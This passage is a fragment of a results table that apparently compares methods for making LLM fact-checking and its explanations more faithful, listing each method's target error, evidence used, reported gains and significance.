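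| FaithLens's reward for explanations (Si, Wang and colleagues) | Uninformative explanations | Documents and labelled statements | 5.7 points in GPT-4.1's ratings, 0.7 in macro-F1 | No |
| Search for better quotes (Zhang and colleagues) | Quotes that support only part of a sentence | The full source | Fully supported claims up from 37% to 85% for Claude Opus 5 | No |
| Highlighting contradictions (Chu and colleagues) | Omitted contrary evidence | All the retrieved documents | Readers found 52% of contradictions instead of 28% | No |
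| Requiring two models to agree (Hobbs and Hinson) | False alarms | The source and three models | 2.7 points more supported statements accepted, 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones caught | Yes, for supported and unsupported statements |
| Majority of five readings (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*) | Verdicts that depend on the order of the evidence | The evidence | 10 more correct verdicts in 300 | Yes: 2 more on supported claims, 9 more on refuted ones |
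| Tribunal as a second opinion (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*) | Invented quotes, and prose that changes the verdict | The evidence | 9 more correct verdicts in 300 | Only for the Tribunal alone |
| Debate and rewriting (Kim and colleagues) | Misstated evidence | The evidence | 6 error-free explanations in 20 instead of 4 | No |
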